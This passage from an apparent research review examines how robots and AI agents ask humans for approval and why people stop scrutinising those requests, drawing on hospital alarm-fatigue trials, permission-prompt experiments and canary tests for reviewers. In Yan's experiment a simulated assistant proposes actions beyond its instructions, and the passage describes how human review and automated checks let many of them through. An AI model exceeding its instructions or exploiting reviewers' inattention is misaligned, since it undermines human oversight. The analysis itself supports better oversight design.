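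The rate of questions could also fall extremely slowly. The proven limit on that rate depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and slower-changing terms, halving the limit takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and more than four trillion times as many when n is 10. A real robot might ask less often than this worst-case limit allows. But an agent that starts with no knowledge will ask most at the beginning, when its owner is forming habits, so the owner could get used to approving everything before the questions become less frequent.

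*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result to agents whose actions permanently change the situations they face later, and which have to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. The agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both fall to zero. The new limit falls faster than the earlier one, but with ten dimensions, halving it still takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Giving the agent data before it starts could greatly reduce the number of questions, which is encouraging for a manufacturer that can train a robot before selling it.

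The methods in both papers still need an available mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent can then learn from experience where it can guarantee that an error will not be catastrophic. But if every situation is far from anything it knows, it has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile. In a home where unfamiliar things turn up every day, a robot using this approach would ask its users no questions but leave many of their jobs undone.

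## Trials of ways to ask less or keep people attentive

Hospitals have tried for more than a decade to remove needless alarms and keep the useful ones, as robot designers would like to do with questions. They widen the limits that set off an alarm, add a short delay so that momentary changes don't trigger it, or adjust the settings for each patient. Many of these programmes cut alarms sharply, but few could have detected a rise in missed emergencies.

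### Removing needless alarms

The team that filmed nurses in Philadelphia also ran a controlled trial of alarm reduction. In *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues randomly assigned four wards of a children's hospital to discuss alarms at their daily safety meetings and compared them with four wards that did not. Staff looked at a printout of the patients with the most alarms and agreed on ways to reduce those alarms.

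Patients whom staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms in the next 24 hours than in the previous 24. Similar patients whom nobody discussed had 38 fewer, probably because the researchers picked patients when they were having many alarms. The discussions therefore account for a drop of about 97. Alarm rates for whole wards did not fall noticeably, because staff on each ward discussed fewer than one patient a day on average.

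Of the agreed changes, 32% stopped monitoring and another 24% limited it to times when the child was asleep or unsupervised. Bonafide and colleagues then followed the discussed patients until they left the hospital. They found no "code blue" emergencies (calls for a resuscitation team) and 26 calls to the rapid response team, none of them related to the changes. Finding no related harm in 580 discussions is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 190.

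*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) reports that a newborn intensive-care unit widened its blood-oxygen alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97% and doubled the delay before an alarm sounded to 20 seconds. The unit also tried a new sensor for part of the project. Low-priority alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. Babies still spent half their time in the target oxygen range, but this average could hide a baby whose oxygen fell dangerously without setting off an alarm.

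This large cut barely changed what staff reported about attention. The share who said they had witnessed a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue fell from 37% to 34%. Some may have been recalling incidents from years earlier, before the cut.

*Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) evaluated software that prompted nurses to adjust a patient's alarm limits after repeated alarms. The targeted alarms fell by only 4.7%, yet significantly fewer nurses reported a situation in which someone ignored an important alarm. The researchers found no alarm-related adverse events before or after the change. At least one member of the team worked for Philips, which makes the software.

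The larger cut should have helped more if attention depended mainly on the number of alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) also concluded, in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, that new default settings and a standard training session were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

Some hospitals report much larger reductions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*, new heart-monitor settings cut one group of heart-rate alarms from 62,793 to 3,970. The hospital had no adverse events from missed heart problems. Code blues fell by half, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the quieter monitors caused that drop. Karimianpour reported 51% fewer alarms in a project on four cardiology wards. A co-author of the project reviewed all deaths and adverse events and attributed none to the new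 settings, but an outside reviewer would have been more convincing. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications and found little direct evidence about how well staff watched patients or whether improvements lasted.

Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center designed a monitoring system to give few alarms. It tracked blood oxygen and heart rate on an orthopaedic ward. According to Health Data Management's *Pulse Oximetry System Slashes Rescue Events*, it paged a nurse only after a reading had stayed beyond its limit for more than 30 seconds. McGrath (2023) reports that about 85% of alarm conditions ended within 30 seconds, and that a patient typically set off two to four alarms in a 12-hour shift.

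Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues found in *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue* that emergency rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patient days and intensive-care transfers from 5.6 to 2.9. The fall in rescue calls ranged from 0 to 65% across the hospital, according to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2012). These figures suggest that a system with rare alarms can protect patients. They don't show that rare alarms worked better than frequent ones would have, because the monitoring system itself was new to the ward.

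A longer delay removes more alarms for some signals, while a wider limit removes more for others. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates from past records that an extra ten-second delay could remove up to 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms but only 11% of low-blood-pressure alarms. Slightly lower limits could remove up to 8% of slow-heartbeat alarms and 68% of low-blood-pressure alarms. If a robot waited a few seconds before asking, it would avoid questions caused by a passing cat or a moving shadow, but not those caused by a motionless cord.

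A household version of the Philadelphia meetings could be a weekly list of the objects that caused the most questions. A resident who saw a lamp on the list could then clip its cord to the wall. Telling the robot to stop checking the lamp would be quicker, but the pitcher would be unprotected if someone later moved it next to the cord.

### Showing how serious a question is

A graded signal shows how likely or severe a danger is, so that people can save their attention for the worst cases. Hospitals use such grades in software that warns doctors when two drugs may be dangerous together. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. At the hospital whose software graded warnings by severity, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe ones, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The 100%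 rate may not reflect clinicians' judgment, because software that did not let them override the most severe warnings would produce the same rate.

People may also override most alerts labeled severe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. One combination of blood-thinning drugs caused about half of the alerts. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, so most were probably reasonable. Experts consulted for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* considered severity grades one of the most important ways to reduce overriding, but the research showed no consensus on how to define them.

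The robot in the household example could mark its strongest suspicions in red. Suppose it set the threshold so high that a needless red question appeared only once every ten days. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, red questions would cover 36% of all hazards, and about one red question in 15 would concern a real hazard. The ordinary questions would cover another 54% of hazards, but only about one in 900 would concern a real hazard, so people would have even less reason to read them than before.

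Hazards that designers didn't list would mostly end up among the ordinary questions. Grading questions therefore helps most with the dangers designers anticipated, and it could make people less careful about the rest.

### Asking at a better moment

A robot can also ask just as many questions but at better times. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues interrupted people at a computer, either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. People worked more slowly, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted mid-task. In another experiment, Mannem and colleagues varied when a robot questioned a human teammate, what it asked and how close it was. All three affected the teammate's performance.

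Both experiments measured how interruptions affected people's work, not whether people noticed a danger. Better timing may still improve answers, because participants in the simulated chemical plant stopped checking alarms when they had too much else to do. If a robot waited until its owner had finished cooking, the owner might look at the lamp properly instead of quickly saying yes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways to keep the people who review AI agents engaged. One proposal is for an agent to finish a logical unit of work and then present all of it for review together. A robot could save the jobs it was unsure about for one conversation in the evening. In the household example, that would mean about ten questions a night, with a real hazard on roughly one night in 56. An "approve all" button would make that hazard very easy to miss.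 The robot would also have to look again before acting, in case someone had moved the lamp or the pitcher since it prepared the question.

A question can wait if nothing gets worse while the robot stands still. A question about the lamp can wait, but one about a smoking pan or a toddler near an open stair gate cannot. If the robot becomes unsure while carrying a pot of hot soup, it should put the pot down somewhere safe and then decide whether the question can wait. The robot may not know how quickly an unlisted hazard could cause harm. Interrupting at once would be sensible if anything in the scene is moving or heating up, though this would bring back some of the interruptions that saving questions was meant to avoid.

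### Making "yes" take some thought

In a phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, varying the appearance of a warning slowed the decline in adherence. Of the changes to a warning's form, this one burdens users least because it takes them almost no extra time. But it only counters habituation, and real hazards remain just as rare among the questions.

Designers can also make approval harder. In a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia, one group received a nearly unavoidable block when they ordered a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that can interact with it. After 57% of these alerts, the clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% under the usual practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately.

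The trial is unusually informative because it measured the harm from excessive caution as well as the change in behaviour. Blocking a household robot will rarely endanger anyone in that way, but it might if the robot were bringing someone their medicine. The person therefore needs a quick way to overrule the block, although being able to overrule it makes the block less effective.

The detailed permission prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested each took about 17 seconds longer to answer. As a rough estimate, ten such questions a day would add about 17 hours of reading a year. If refusals of hazardous actions rose from 45% to 76%, as refusals of unsafe requests did in the experiment, the household would prevent about two more accidents a year, with more than eight hours of extra reading for each, and many people would switch the questions off before doing that much reading.

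Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, or say what assumption their approval rests on. A robot could show a picture of the lamp and ask "What might move if I pull this?" before it suggests anything. This is one of the few remedies that could directly help with an unlisted hazard, because it relies on the person to name the danger. Answering such questions ten times a day would be exhausting, though, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance.

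A stop button asks less of people because it lets them correct a careless yes. Terashima and colleagues gave restaurant customers a button to tell a serving robot that something had gone wrong, and a language model worked out what to fix. The robot completed 43 of 50 tasks (86%) with the button and 21 of 38 (55%) without it. Only eight of the 43 successes came from a button press. Without them, the robot would still have completed 70% of its tasks, so about half of the improvement came from something else, perhaps easier orders or different customers. Some customers didn't notice the robot's mistakes, and people at home would notice fewer if they were in another room.

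### Planted tests and training

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. The screener is told straight away that it was a test. These tests make threats seem more common than they are, which should counter the low-prevalence effect. Supervisors can also use the tests to see how attentive each screener is. In laboratory searches, Wolfe and colleagues found that brief practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better criterion once targets became rare again. Several other attempts to correct the criterion had failed.

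The ideal user described earlier, who weighs both kinds of error equally, stops 27% of hazards when one question in 556 concerns a real hazard. If the robot added one convincing test a week, that user would stop 55% of hazards, and with one test a day, 77%. The daily tests would also lead the user to stop a harmless action about once a week. These figures assume that people treat tests and real hazards alike, but they won't if the tests are easy to recognise.

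A robot could test people without creating any physical danger. It could show an altered picture, or propose an obviously bad plan and cancel it if the person agreed, much as Anthropic changed only the text of a command. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests canaries and suggest using missed ones to decide when a reviewer needs a break or retraining. A household has no supervisor to arrange either, but if someone missed most of the tests, the robot could decline doubtful jobs instead of asking that person about them. After a year of weekly tests, it could estimate a person's reliability on them to within about 14 percentage points.

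No one appears to have tried planted tests with household robots, and it is unclear whether people would accept them at home. Screeners are paid and know that tests are part of the job, whereas a resident who opens an alarming picture at work may be frightened for no reason. Repeated tests could also teach people to dismiss a real hazard as another test. At a minimum, everyone who answers questions should agree to the tests beforehand, and the robot should reveal each test as soon as they respond. Even then, designers can only plant hazards they have thought of, so a good score might be weak evidence that someone would notice the snagged cord.

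Training can also improve attention without changing the signals. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses by 60 nurses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after a four-hour workshop. The gain was modest, and most robot owners would not spend four hours on training. A simple reminder may be more practical. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, two groups of nurses worked under the same alarm-management programme, but response times improved only in the group that also received the reminder.

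### Rules written in advance

A household could answer some of the robot's questions in advance, for instance by telling it never to move glassware. Yan tested this approach too. Besides the 34 people who decided on every action of the simulated assistant, another 35 first set rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

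The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of actions beyond their instructions that people blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules than without (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people without rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

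The approval rates are not quite comparable, because people who chose "never" were no longer asked about those actions. But even counting the actions their rules blocked, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead among the rule-writers, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, in the original random sample. The experiment does not explain the gap, but the rule-writers may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them. They reported feeling just as much in control as everyone else.

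Fewer prompts did not reliably save time either, once Yan included the time people spent writing rules. In this experiment, a rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. People could not have known in advance that the rule would block nothing necessary, and a robot's owner would face the same difficulty.

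Rules also depend on software that recognises when they apply. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort software tools into categories and found that a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced these failures to 11% but raised unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. A robot that cannot see where the cord goes cannot detect that a rule against pulling snagged cords applies. A broader rule, such as never moving heavy things while the toddler is in the room, could prevent an accident that nobody foresaw, but it would delay some jobs.

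### A second look before anyone answers

For another group in Yan's experiment, a language model reviewed each action first. It allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the instructions. This is close to ideal, since it removed only needless questions and raised the share of requests that users should refuse from 39% to 70%.

People still did not answer more carefully. They blocked 54% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything, a difference that could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that people will pay more attention once a robot removes its needless questions. But bad requests were already common and each person saw only one simulated day, so the experiment could show little about what happens when bad requests are rare or people are tired of being asked. Removing several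 hundred harmless questions about cords might help more.

Hospitals sometimes have people screen alerts before they reach nurses. In one hospital, dedicated monitor watchers intercepted 87% of 20,775 heart-monitor alerts over two months. A household has nobody to do this, so a robot would need an automatic check, such as the classifier that blocked 89% of Anthropic's dangerous commands.

Suppose a second check drops 80% of the example robot's needless questions but also 10% of the useful ones. The household would get two needless questions a day instead of ten, and the robot would ask about 81% of hazards. If the threshold were raised to get the same reduction in needless questions, the robot would ask about 73% of hazards. The second check is better if it drops fewer than about 19% of the useful questions.

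That margin may not hold for unlisted hazards. If the second model examines the same picture and was trained on similar data, it may classify the cord as harmless, as most cords are, and cancel the one question that mattered. Looking from the other side of the lamp is more promising because it provides new evidence. If the cord is still hidden, the robot should ask, because failing to see a hazard from two angles doesn't show that the cord is free. A check that reviews only the robot's questions also can't catch the 10% of hazards that the robot never flagged. Catching those would require checking every action, which would produce some new false alarms.

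The table compares the remedies. Planted tests for robots, saved safety questions and most of the measures in Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue are still only proposals for home use.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Effect on the number of queries or alarms | Effect on missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted limits, delays and settings | Randomized trial on eight wards by Bonafide and colleagues; several before-and-after studies | Large fall for patients whom staff discussed, none across whole wards; up to 64% in McCauley and colleagues | No harm attributed to the changes, but the studies could have missed rare harm |
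| Severity grades | Comparison of two hospitals; override records from a third | None, unless low grades stay silent | Clinicians accepted more severe warnings at one hospital but overrode 88% at another; effect on patients unclear |
| Better timing and grouping | Experiments on interrupted work | Same number, fewer interruptions | Unknown |
| Varied appearance | Three-week experiment with phone permissions | None | Adherence fell less; no test with physical hazards |
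| Approval that takes effort | Randomized trial of a drug-order block; experiment with detailed prompts | None, but each answer takes longer | More unsafe requests stopped; the block delayed treatment for four patients |
| Planted tests | Laboratory searches for rare targets | Slight rise | Better detection in the laboratory; unknown at home |
| Rules written in advance | Experiment by Yan | 39% fewer prompts | More excessive actions went ahead |
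| Automatic check first | Another group in the same experiment | 44% fewer prompts | No clear change in what people blocked; unlisted hazards may pass both checks |
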